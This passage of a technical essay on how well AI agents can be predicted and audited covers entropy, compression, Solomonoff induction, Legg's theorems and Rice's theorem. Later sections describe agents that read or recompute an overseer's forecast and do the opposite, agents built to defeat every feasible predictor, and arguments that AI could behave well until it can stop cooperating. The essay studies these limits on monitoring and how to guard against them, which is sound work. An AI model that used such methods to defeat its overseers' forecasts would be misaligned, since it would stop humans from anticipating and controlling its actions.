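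The error can also go the other way if the auditor assumes the observer has already worked out the state. Subtracting the even process's full excess entropy from the entropy of two-step blocks gives 0.44 bits per step, which makes the process look more predictable than it is.

Lengthening the window until the estimate stops falling can also fail. For example, an agent might flip a coin for each of two cases, approve the third if those two decisions differed and escalate it if they matched, and then start again. Its entropy rate is also 2/3 of a bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle begins has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next action, whether they use no previous actions or one. An auditor who stopped there would mistake this agent for the coin agent. The estimate drops to 0.918 bits only when the observer uses two previous actions. Something similar may partly explain why the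 estimates for SWE-agent traces levelled off too early.

Processes that no fixed window can fully capture seem to be the normal case. *The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,132,613 two-symbol processes with six causal states each and found that 98% have no finite window that always suffices. But the pasts for which a window fails quickly become rare as the window grows. In the even process, for example, a window of 20 actions contains only approvals about once in a thousand times. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) describes the returns from longer windows as exponentially diminishing for such processes in general.

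*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, 2016) gives a guarantee that applies well beyond these examples. If past and future share I bits of information, a forecaster that uses only the last I/ε symbols can come within ε bits of the lowest possible average surprise. For the even process and an error of 0.01 bits, this formula gives 92 actions, though ten are enough. Some processes do need windows about as long as the formula gives.

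The guarantee is harder to use when the observer has to learn the probabilities from a log, because estimating them for long windows takes a very long log. An observer who has guessed that the even process approves in pairs has only one probability left to estimate. An observer who knows the right kind of model can therefore need much less data.

### How predictive information grows

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define predictive information as the information that a log of N steps carries about everything that follows, and study how it changes as the log gets longer. As N goes to infinity, predictive information approaches the excess entropy, if that is finite.

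Bialek and colleagues begin with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic "spins", each of which points up or down and influences others. In the first chain, neighbours influence each other with a fixed strength. In the second, that strength changes at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influence each other, and all the strengths change at random. Block entropy grew almost in proportion to block length in all three chains, so plotting it showed no qualitative difference between them. Subtracting the proportional part leaves the predictive information, which was constant in the first chain, grew logarithmically with block length in the second, and grew as a power of block length in the third.

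**The memory needed can stay finite.** This is true for the golden mean process, the even process and every periodic agent, provided that the observer already knows the rule and its probabilities. Once the observer has worked out the current state, older records don't improve its predictions.

**Predictive information can grow logarithmically.** This happens when the observer knows the form of the model but has to learn K numbers in it. After N steps, the predictive information is about (K/2) log₂ N bits, plus a constant. For the Markov expense agent of the previous section, with its two transition probabilities unknown, that is about 10 bits after 1,000 steps. The agent's log then holds about 560 bits of entropy, so less than 2% of it helps with prediction, and that share shrinks as the log grows. Not yet knowing the numbers adds about 0.72 K/N bits of surprise per step, so doubling the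 length of the log halves this extra surprise.

**Predictive information can grow as a power of N.** This happens when no fixed list of numbers describes the agent, so the observer keeps learning finer detail as the log gets longer. Bialek and colleagues consider an observer who must learn the distribution of a continuous quantity, such as the size of an agent's payments, and knows only that the distribution is smooth. The observer can divide the range into about √N bins, and the predictive information grows in proportion to √N. The extra surprise per step falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

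An auditor who knows which kind of growth applies can judge whether a longer log is worth waiting for. Written language may show power-law growth. Crutchfield and Feldman cite studies of texts ranging from the Bible to a software manual, in which the entropy estimate approached its limit roughly as one over the square root of the window length. If the same holds for text written by language-model agents, an observer reading all of it would keep finding new regularities for a very long time, even if they could quickly learn the patterns in a coarse list of the agents' actions.

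But the growth doesn't show where the regularity comes from. Bialek and colleagues point out that unknown parameters and long-range correlations can both produce the same growth. The Thue–Morse sequence has no randomness and no unknown parameters. It starts with A and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with A and E swapped, giving AE, AEEA, AEEAEAAE and so on. Its entropy rate is 0, but its predictive information grows logarithmically, and no process with finitely many states can generate it. An observer who remembers ten symbols still has 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and an observer who remembers 100 has 0.01 bits.

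### Computing time

Causal states and predictive information improve on the entropy rate by counting the memory and data that prediction requires, but they don't count computing time. Crutchfield and Feldman list difficult calculation among the reasons a process can look random, but none of their measures includes that difficulty. Bialek and colleagues note that there may be no efficient algorithm for finding the model behind a series, and set the issue aside. Epiplexity, a measure of structure for observers with a time limit, is one attempt to include computing time.

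The keyed agent shows how much this omission can matter. Its predictive information stays finite because it can never exceed the 128 bits in its key. A log of 200 decisions would almost certainly fit only one key, and an observer with that key would need to remember only the key and the current place in the stream. The agent is therefore easy to learn by these measures, but finding the key by trying every possibility is hopeless in practice.

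## Compression as a measure of predictability

The measures so far describe a probability distribution, which an auditor with a single log has to guess. Compression applies to the log itself. If a short program can print a log of a million decisions, the log contains some regularity, whatever produced it.

Probability alone can't express this. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, compares these two sequences:

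- 01000110110000010100111001
- 10010011011000111011010000

The first sequence lists every binary string in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), and the second came from flipping a quarter. A fair coin produces each with probability 1 in 2²⁶. If the list went on forever, every block of symbols would turn up as often as in coin flips, so an entropy estimate based on block frequencies would approach 1 bit per step. But a few lines of code can print the list, and anyone who recognises the rule can predict every symbol.

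### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes it print x and stop, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

For a log of a million decisions, the alternating agent's complexity is perhaps a few hundred bits. The keyed agent's complexity is at most the length of its generator's code plus 128 bits for the key. If the exception agent escalated once in the million decisions, a program for its log needs a short loop that prints approvals and about 20 bits to specify where the escalation occurred. The coin agent's complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible logs. There are 2ⁿ possible logs of n decisions but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one log in 2ᶜ has a program that saves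 more than c bits. For example, fewer than one log in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

The complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with a translator, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most the translator's length. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, puts the size of the universal machine behind this dependence at hundreds to thousands of bits. That matters little for a log of a million decisions, but for a log of 26 the choice of language can determine the result, since some language has a one-symbol command that prints exactly that log.

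No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, someone could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds N bits. The second program consists of the first one, a short loop and the number N, which takes about log₂ N bits to write down. For a large enough N, the whole program is shorter than N bits. But the string it prints has a complexity above N bits, so no program that short can print it, which is a contradiction. Vitányi connects this to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words" describes that number in 13 words.

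Running all the short programs to see which of them print x doesn't get around this, because some never stop and no general method can identify them. An observer who runs them for longer may keep finding shorter programs for x, but can't in general tell whether they have found the shortest.

### Three definitions of randomness

Three quite different definitions of randomness are equivalent for infinite sequences. If an agent always approves odd-numbered cases and flips a fair coin for the others, its sequence of decisions fails all three.

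The first definition is incompressibility. A sequence is random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the complexity of its first n symbols is at least n − c. The half-random agent's first n decisions need only about n/2 bits, so the shortfall grows without limit. (The definition requires programs that mark their own end. Without that rule, Vitányi explains, the complexity of every sequence keeps dipping further below n, so nothing would count as random.)

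Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of randomness uses statistical tests. A test gives each sequence a score, and coin flips may score m or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. One test counts how many odd-numbered cases the agent approves before it first escalates one. The half-random agent never escalates an odd-numbered case, so its score is infinite and it fails. A sequence is random if it passes every effective test, meaning every test whose failures a program can detect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that without this restriction no sequence would be random, because for any sequence there is a test that only that sequence fails.

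The last definition involves a gambler who starts with €1 and can stake any part of their money on each decision at even odds. A sequence is random if no effective betting strategy makes the gambler's money grow without limit. A strategy is effective if a program can approximate its winnings ever more closely from below. The half-random agent's decisions are not random by this definition, because a gambler who stakes everything on approval in odd-numbered cases and nothing in the others doubles their money every two decisions. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1971 that this definition is equivalent to Martin-Löf's.

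A counting argument shows why a log can be compressed if a gambler can win enough money betting on it. A gambler betting on a fair coin has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of ever multiplying their money by 2ᵏ. So a gambler with a given strategy can do this on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ binary logs of length n. We can describe any one of these logs by its position in a list of them, which takes n − k bits, plus a description of the betting strategy.

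The equivalence depends on letting the gambler vary the stakes. Richard von Mises had earlier proposed that a sequence is random if no rule for choosing which steps to bet on changes the long-run share of wins. Vitányi notes that some sequences pass this test for every rule a program can carry out, even though their complexity grows only slightly faster than log n. Such sequences are about as compressible as a sequence can be without being completely regular.

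Zenil's summary of the equivalence, that "simple" means predictable and "random" means unpredictable, is too strong for an auditor's purposes. A sequence that isn't random has some regularity a gambler can exploit, but the rest may be pure noise, as half of the half-random agent's decisions are. The gambler also has unlimited time to compute between bets, which an auditor does not.

The counting argument gives auditors a test for finite logs. If an auditor chooses a compression program in advance and it shortens a log of n yes-or-no decisions to fewer than n − 20 bits, the chance that a fair coin would produce a log this compressible is below one in a million. If the program fails to compress the log, that doesn't show the log is random, since a better program might succeed.

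### How complexity relates to entropy

When a log comes from a simple random source, its expected complexity per symbol approaches the entropy rate. Ratsaby (2009), in *Random Scattering of Bits by Prediction*, quotes the exact textbook result for independent draws from an alphabet of m symbols:

H ≤ E[K(x | n)]/n ≤ H + (m − 1)(log₂ n)/n + c/n,

where H is the entropy of one symbol, K(x | n) is the complexity when the program gets the log's length n for free, and c is a constant. Consider an agent that approves each claim independently with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.469 bits per step, so its expected complexity over 1,000 steps is at least 469 bits and at most about 479 plus the constant. The same limit holds for Markov chains.

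The keyed agent is also regular by both measures. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) calls a sequence regular if a simple model can generate it and the sequence has low conditional entropy given its past. The keyed agent meets both conditions.

Entropy and algorithmic complexity differ for a deterministic agent with a complicated rule. Suppose a builder flips a coin a million times, stores the results in a table, and has the agent read its decisions from the table. Once the table is fixed, two runs always match, so the policy's entropy is zero. The algorithmic complexity of the agent's log is still about a million bits. That figure would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the agent would act the same on a second run.

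### Solomonoff induction

The best argument that compressible agents are predictable comes from a forecasting method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the log so far, and gives a program of length |p| a weight of 2⁻|ᵖ|. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, the forecast probability that the next symbol is a is

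M(xa) / M(x).

Suppose some program of k bits prints the agent's entire sequence of decisions. That program contributes 2⁻ᵏ to M(x), however long the log x gets, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. The forecaster's surprises at the individual steps add up to log₂(1/M(x)), so their total never exceeds k bits. Each time the forecaster gives the true decision a probability of one half or less, the total grows by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most k times.

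If the keyed agent's generator and key fit into 5,000 bits, this forecaster makes at most 5,000 mistakes in total, so over a million cases it is right at least 99.5% of the time. A similar bound holds for agents that act at random. If a k-bit program computes the agent's probabilities, the expected sum of the squared errors in the forecast probability of approval, over all steps, is at most about 0.35k. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities.

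The bound limits how many mistakes the forecaster makes but not when it makes them. The forecaster could well miss the exception agent's first escalation, because "always approve" has a shorter program than "always approve, except under this condition" and fits the log just as well until the condition arises. A small total number of errors is therefore little help to an auditor who needs to know whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action.

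The argument also assumes unlimited computation. The forecaster has to run every possible program, including those that never stop, so no computer can calculate M exactly. Even trying every key of one known generator, a far smaller task, would take too much computation. A simple computable forecaster can't replace this one, because any computable forecaster that learns to predict every simple sequence must itself be complex.

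*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes language models as approximations of the perfect compressor, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title. This dispute doesn't matter for the keyed agent, because a model that runs in a feasible amount of time can't break a secure generator.

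### What ordinary compressors measure

A compressed log and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original log. The length of that program is an upper bound on the log's complexity, so compression can show that a log is simple but not that it is complex.

Many common compressors use Lempel–Ziv methods, which replace repeated sequences with references to earlier occurrences. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how neural networks memorise sequences, uses one such method, LZW, as a stand-in for description length, but explicitly not as a measure of absolute complexity.

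1. Start with a dictionary that contains each single symbol.
2. Find the longest dictionary entry that matches the next part of the log, and output its number.
3. Add that entry plus the symbol after it to the dictionary as a new entry.
4. Repeat from where the match ended.

Here 1 stands for approve and 0 for escalate. LZW splits the alternating agent's first 26 decisions into ten pieces: 1, 0, 10, 101, 01, 010, 1010, 10101, 0101 and 0. It outputs one number for each piece, using enough bits to distinguish the entries in the dictionary at that point. The first piece takes 1 bit, the next two take 2 bits each, the next four take 3 each, and the last three take 4 each. The table compares the result with Vitányi's two sequences.

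| Log of 26 decisions | Pieces | Compressed length |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating agent | 10 | 29 bits |
| All binary strings in order | 13 | 41 bits |
| Flips of a quarter | 13 | 41 bits |

All three compressed logs are longer than the original 26 bits, and the perfectly regular list compresses no better than the coin flips. The alternating agent's log compresses better as it gets longer. Its first 1,000 decisions take 321 bits, and its first million take about 20,000, or 0.02 bits per step. This is still far above the log's true complexity, because LZW cannot encode the rule "alternate forever" and instead builds up longer and longer repeats.

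A related measure counts the distinct phrases in a log. *Why We Experience Society Differently* (2025) applies it to simulated people's changing opinions and interprets a high count as unpredictability. For the sequences above, the count is 11 for the ordered list and 10 for the coin flips. No sequence of 26 symbols can have a higher count than the list, because every string in it is a new phrase. A low count is good evidence of regularity, but a high one can come from a rule that the method doesn't detect.

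The compression ratio also depends on how the log is encoded. Writing out the words "approve" and "escalate", each with a space after it, takes 68 bits per decision on average. A perfect compressor would reduce a long log from the coin agent to 1 bit per decision, which is 1.5% of the original size. Someone who saw only this ratio might think the agent was extremely regular. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) divides the compressed size of a text by its original size, which is reasonable for comparing texts in the same format. Bits per decision are a much safer measure for comparing agents with different log formats.

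A forecaster can serve as a compressor through arithmetic coding, which spends about log₂(1/p) bits on a symbol to which the forecaster gave probability p. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, note that the full code is less than 2 bits longer than the forecaster's total surprise, which is the sum of log₂(1/p) over all symbols. If the forecaster always gives approval a probability of 0.9 and escalation 0.1, a log of 90 approvals and 10 escalations takes about 47 bits. Language models forecast text, so they can compress any trace written as text.

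The code length depends on everything the encoder and decoder share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the model, the formatting rules and the way the model splits text into tokens as shared. Qin and Zhang also include tools, and they found that components such as a chess rules engine or a document retriever shortened the code in all five of their small experiments. To bound a log's complexity without assuming a shared model, an auditor would also have to count the bits needed to describe the model. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to store directly, far more than it could save on an ordinary agent log.

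### Compression of agent traces

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measures how compressible the actions of nine coding agents are on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. It compresses them by repeatedly merging actions that often occur together into larger chunks. The table also gives the entropy of each agent's mix of actions and the accuracy of forecasts of its next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. The models are now old.

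| Scaffold and model | Compression ratio | Entropy (bits) | Next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 | 0.077 | 0.00 | 82% |
| Moatless, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.417 | 3.71 | 73% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 | 0.417 | 5.26 | 61% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 0.425 | 5.76 | 60% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 0.443 | 5.47 | 57% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 | 0.471 | 5.14 | 54% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 0.537 | 5.58 | 46% |
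| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 | 0.559 | 5.56 | 50% |
| DARS, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.572 | 4.44 | 46% |

The more compressible agents were easier to forecast. The rank correlation between compression ratio and accuracy is about −0.97, compared with −0.46 for entropy, probably because this entropy ignores the order of actions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has the third-lowest entropy but is tied for the least predictable. The sample is only nine agents, but the pattern also holds among the six that share a scaffold, with only one pair out of order.

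Agentless follows a fixed procedure of 13 steps. Its ratio of 0.077 is about 1/13, which suggests that the method merged each whole run into a single chunk. If so, a forecaster that tracked the position in the procedure should be nearly perfect. The measured 82% is probably due to the forecaster having too little memory rather than to any real uncertainty about the agent.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from robotics. The researchers rewarded simulated robots for behaviour in which past states and actions help predict later ones. They recorded 30 runs of 1,000 steps for each of eight tasks, rounded every number to one decimal place, and compressed the recordings with bzip2, a standard program. Without the rounding, the nearly random later digits dominated the file sizes. Their robots' files were the smallest on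 average, and a separate model predicted their robots' actions with the smallest errors at every time horizon tested. This doesn't show that compressibility by itself causes predictability, since the training encouraged both.

Compression has been less informative about short texts. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) measured how much an agent's comments had in common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by compressing pairs of them separately and together. By this measure, 67.5% of agents varied their comments a lot. The paper avoided the method for comparing comments with posts, because the compressor's overhead dominates at the typical length of 22 tokens. The same problem may have inflated the 67.5% figure.

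Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, warns against treating a compressed trace as an explanation of a policy. Liu separately trained eight small networks to balance a pole and described each one's behaviour with a set of if-then rules. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but on new states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give with two possible actions. Liu's attempts to compress the logs themselves also worked poorly, and one made the audit log larger.

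### Separating structure from noise

A log's complexity combines its regularities and its noise in a single number. A two-part code separates them. The first part describes a model, and the second gives the other information needed to reconstruct the log from that model. The best model minimises the total length of the two parts.

A model that treats 1,000 decisions by the Markov expense agent as fair coin flips takes almost no bits to describe, but encoding the decisions then takes 1,000 bits. A model with only the overall share of approvals takes about 5 bits to describe, and the decisions take 650. The Markov model has two probabilities, which take about 10 bits, and the decisions take roughly 560. A model that uses the last eight actions has 256 probabilities, which would take nearly 1,300 bits at the same precision and barely shorten the encoded decisions any further. The Markov model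 therefore gives the shortest total description, at about 570 bits, of which about 10 describe structure.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-part code to train language-model agents. The first part is a dictionary of short action sequences, such as exploring a room, taking an object, changing it and delivering it. The second part lists which dictionary entries make up each successful run. Training penalises successful runs that need many entries, which improved success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks compared with standard training or a simple length penalty. The paper also proves that a dictionary that works well on enough runs will probably work on new ones, provided that the policy and the mix of tasks stay the same.

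Kolmogorov's structure function describes the trade-off by giving the fewest bits that the second part can take for each limit on the model's length. Sophistication is the length of the shortest model for which the two parts together are about as short as the shortest program for the log. It is close to zero for the alternating agent, whose whole log is simple, and for the coin agent, whose best model is "any sequence of this length". For the keyed agent, a good model is the set of all logs that the generator can produce. Choosing one of them takes 128 bits, so the key counts as noise and only the generator's code can count as structure.

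Strings with very high sophistication exist, but nobody can certify that a particular string is one of them. A log can always serve as its own model, with nothing left over, so its sophistication can't exceed its complexity by more than a small constant. A proof that a log has high sophistication would therefore also prove that it has high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent system of mathematical axioms can prove that a string has complexity above N only for N up to some fixed limit. The argument uses the Berry paradox again. Without such a limit, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one that some string has complexity above N, and then print that string. For a large enough N, the program would be shorter than N bits, so the proven statement would be false.

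An auditor can show that a log is simple by producing a short program that prints it. Beyond Chaitin's limit, the only possible evidence that an agent's log contains a large amount of irreducible structure is that attempts to find a shorter model have failed.

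## Short programs that are hard to forecast

An agent may be impossible to forecast in practice even if its program is very short. It may also be easy to forecast even if its decisions have no short description. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves several theorems about the relationship between description length and ease of prediction. In Legg's setting, an agent's decisions form an endless sequence that some program can print. A predictor is a program that reads the decisions so far and always stops with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can say when that will be. Predictors can use unlimited time and data.

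### Simple predictors for complex sequences

Suppose the agent that reads its decisions from a table of a million coin flips approves every case after it reaches the end of the table. Its decisions still have a complexity of about a million bits. But a predictor that always guesses "approve" learns the sequence, because it makes no mistakes after the first million decisions.

If the agent instead goes through the table repeatedly, a slightly longer predictor works. It looks for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the log and assumes the pattern will continue. It is wrong about half the time on the first pass and almost never after that. Under Legg's definition, which ignores early mistakes, this predictor learns every repeating sequence, but it doesn't help an auditor whose log covers only part of the first pass.

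### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

No predictor learns every sequence. For any predictor p, Legg constructs an agent that p always gets wrong:

1. Run p on an empty log, and do the opposite of what it guesses.
2. Add that decision to the log, run p again, and do the opposite of the new guess.
3. Carry on in the same way for ever.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever action has been more common so far, and guesses "escalate" when the two are tied. The construction then produces the alternating agent, which approves the first case, escalates the second, approves the third and so on. The predictor is wrong about every decision.

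The contrarian agent's program is the predictor's program plus a few lines that reverse the guess, so its decisions are only slightly more complex than the predictor. Randomizing the predictor's guesses helps only a little, because the agent can estimate the probability of each guess and take the action the predictor is less likely to guess. This limits the predictor's accuracy to about 50%.

A predictor that can learn all simple sequences therefore cannot itself be simple. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits. It fails on its own contrarian sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the contrarian sequence is at most a constant more complex than p, so p must have a complexity of at least n minus that constant.

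Legg also shows that a predictor of only slightly more than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits and searches for one whose output matches the log. The predictor can't compute which programs will stop printing symbols, so it contains a count of the programs that print for ever. Once that many have printed enough symbols, it can stop waiting for the others. The count takes about n bits to write down, and no algorithm can compute it for every n.

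### The size of the smallest predictor

Legg proposes an alternative measure of complexity, the length of the smallest predictor that learns a sequence ω:

K̇(ω) = min { |p| : p learns ω }.

The shortest program that learns to predict a sequence can't be longer than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, because a program that prints the sequence can be used as a predictor. It can be far shorter, as with an agent that repeats a fixed table of coin flips.

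Some sequences need a large predictor. A combined predictor can count the mistakes of every predictor shorter than n bits and, at each step, output the prediction of the one with the fewest mistakes so far. If an agent always acts contrary to that output, the predictor with the fewest mistakes gains another at every step. Every count therefore grows without limit, so no predictor shorter than n bits learns the agent's decisions.

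But such sequences are practically impossible to compute, so no real agent produces them. Legg proves that one fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program can print the first n symbols within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n decisions, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next output of the first one that matches the log. Any agent that acts in a reasonable time meets the 2ⁿ-step condition, so the keyed agent's K̇ is about as low as the alternating agent's. But if the keyed agent's program has 5,000 bits, the predictor doesn't try that program until it has seen 5,000 decisions, and by then a single guess can take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

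The contrarian construction still works when computing time is limited, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, so does the agent that defeats it. For the same reason, general predictors must still be complex even when the complexity measure accounts for time. The simple predictors for the table-driven agents also still work, since they run quickly. The fixed predictor does not. It would still work if only the agent's time were limited, and Legg's kind of learning would then be trivial. Legg concludes that a realistic theory probably has to restrict both the agent and the predictor.

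The contrarian agent is guaranteed to defeat only the predictor its builder chose in advance. A different predictor with slightly more time can easily learn to predict the same agent. The keyed agent is meant to defeat every feasible predictor at once, which the diagonal argument alone can't establish.

Legg's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about general predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The proof adapts Chaitin's argument about proofs of high complexity. If the system could prove this of some predictor, a program could search for the proof and print the predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and roughly log₂ n bits to specify n, but the predictor it printed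 would have a complexity of about n, which is impossible for large n.

Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, so an auditor can't expect a forecaster that is proven to work for all agents of even modest complexity. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a forecaster works for one particular agent.

### Agents that can see the forecast

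The contrarian construction matters in practice if an agent can compute or read its overseer's forecast. An expense agent that finds the forecast in a shared file needs only the rule "do the opposite of the forecast" to make the overseer wrong every time, however good the overseer's method. A second observer who reads the same file can always predict the agent correctly by reversing the forecast, as long as they keep their own forecasts out of the file.

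Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, apply this idea to robots that can read each other's programs. Their observer has a module meant to predict whether a robot's next message to another robot will obey some rule. They build a robot that calls the same module. When it meets a robot of its own type in a certain kind of situation, it runs the module to predict whether a robot like itself will obey the rule there. If the module returns yes, the robot sends a message that breaks the rule, and if the module returns no, it sends one that obeys the rule, so the module is wrong in both cases.

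The proof doesn't require the module to be an algorithm, but the robot has to be able to call it. For robots with limited memory, the theorem therefore covers only modules that are "feasible at robot-scale".

An overseer can block the construction by withholding the forecast, but hiding the forecast file may not be enough, because an agent with the overseer's program and the same inputs can recompute the forecast. The overseer must then withhold something the forecast depends on, such as part of the program or some of the data. Secret coin flips alone don't help much, given the 50% limit above.

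The other defence is an overseer that the agent cannot simulate. An overseer that has a deterministic agent's code and inputs, and more computing time than the agent, can run a copy to find the agent's next action. The agent can't do the same to the overseer, because simulating the overseer would include simulating itself, and it would run out of time. If each tried to run the other in full, neither computation would ever end. This defence depends on knowing how much computing time the agent can use, including time on any outside machines that its tools can reach.

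### Logical depth

An overseer who runs a copy of the agent still has to wait for the copy to finish. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, which measures how long a string's short descriptions take to run. One common version defines the depth of a string x as

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

The logical depth of a string x is the shortest running time among programs that print x and are at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does so. The allowance s keeps the depth from depending on a program that is only a few bits shorter than the alternatives but much slower.

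The alternating agent's log is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. The coin agent's log is also shallow because its shortest programs do little more than copy it out. A third agent, which works through a long fixed list of chess positions and approves a case if White wins from the corresponding position under perfect play, would probably produce a very deep log. Its program is short, but the computation would take far too long, and nobody knows a shortcut.

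The keyed agent's log is shallow because its generator is fast. The log is hard to forecast because the key is hard to find, but depth measures only the time it takes to run a program that the observer already has. The chess-position agent is hard to forecast in practice even for an auditor who has all the code.

Limited memory can also make a short program's output hard to forecast. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii, 2009) gives the example of the binary digits of π. A short program generates them all, so the best computable predictor makes no mistakes. But a machine with a fixed amount of memory keeps making mistakes, because the digits never settle into a repeating pattern.

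A long run doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) discusses busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They run on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape. One program with six states, whose instructions fit into less than 60 bits, runs for over 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Nobody could count that many steps one at a time, so researchers must have found a shortcut to get this figure.

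Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some programs are so complex that nobody can predict their behaviour without running them. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. The claim that a particular agent is irreducible is usually a conjecture, because a proof would have to rule out every shortcut for predicting its behaviour. Even if the claim is true, the agent's behaviour may be unpredictable only in its fine details. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when an observer ignores small-scale details.

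### From Rice's theorem to the impossibility of auditing

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to behavioural properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide for every agent whether it will cause harm. For any program T and input I, they construct an agent that first runs T on I and then does something harmful, so it causes harm exactly when T stops. An algorithm that could decide whether each such agent is harmful could therefore decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The usual proof uses another contrarian program, which runs the algorithm to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

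The argument that auditing is impossible then runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether an agent ever takes a forbidden action is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could be running any program at all.
3. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program.
4. So no auditor can certify a sufficiently capable agent.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to conclude that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible. Their argument concerns whether an agent will *ever* take a forbidden action. It doesn't rule out forecasting the next action of an agent that always acts within, say, a minute, because an auditor with the code can run it for a minute and see what it does. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robots also always act in finite time, which is one reason the two researchers couldn't simply cite Rice's theorem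 and needed their own proofs.

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence. A person who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. At most, this shows that an unaided person will fail. An auditor with a copy of the system and enough hardware could predict its decisions by running it, without being able to come up with them alone. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still be better than chance.

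*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) argues that nobody can reliably predict some capabilities of advanced AI before they appear. The reasons include slow human reactions and the possibility that a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop cooperating. The paper cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem as formal support. Most of the other reasons show only that monitoring is hard, not that it is impossible, and the paper recommends partial remedies such as full logs, adversarial testing and AI systems that monitor each other.

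### Proofs about particular agents

Rice's theorem says that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, but an algorithm can still give right answers about many of them, so the argument from the theorem fails at its last step. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the example of NP-complete problems, a family of hard computational problems. Mathematicians have identified many of them, even though Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that recognises them all. Similarly, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that every algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases but can still be right about others.

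The busy beaver problem shows how hard it can be to forecast what a short program will do. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines probably ran forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that settled which five-state machines run forever. No algorithm can determine this for machines of every size.

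An auditor can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to certify any agent that the checker can't verify. Rice's theorem allows a checker of this kind that never gives false assurance, but the auditor will reject some harmless agents.

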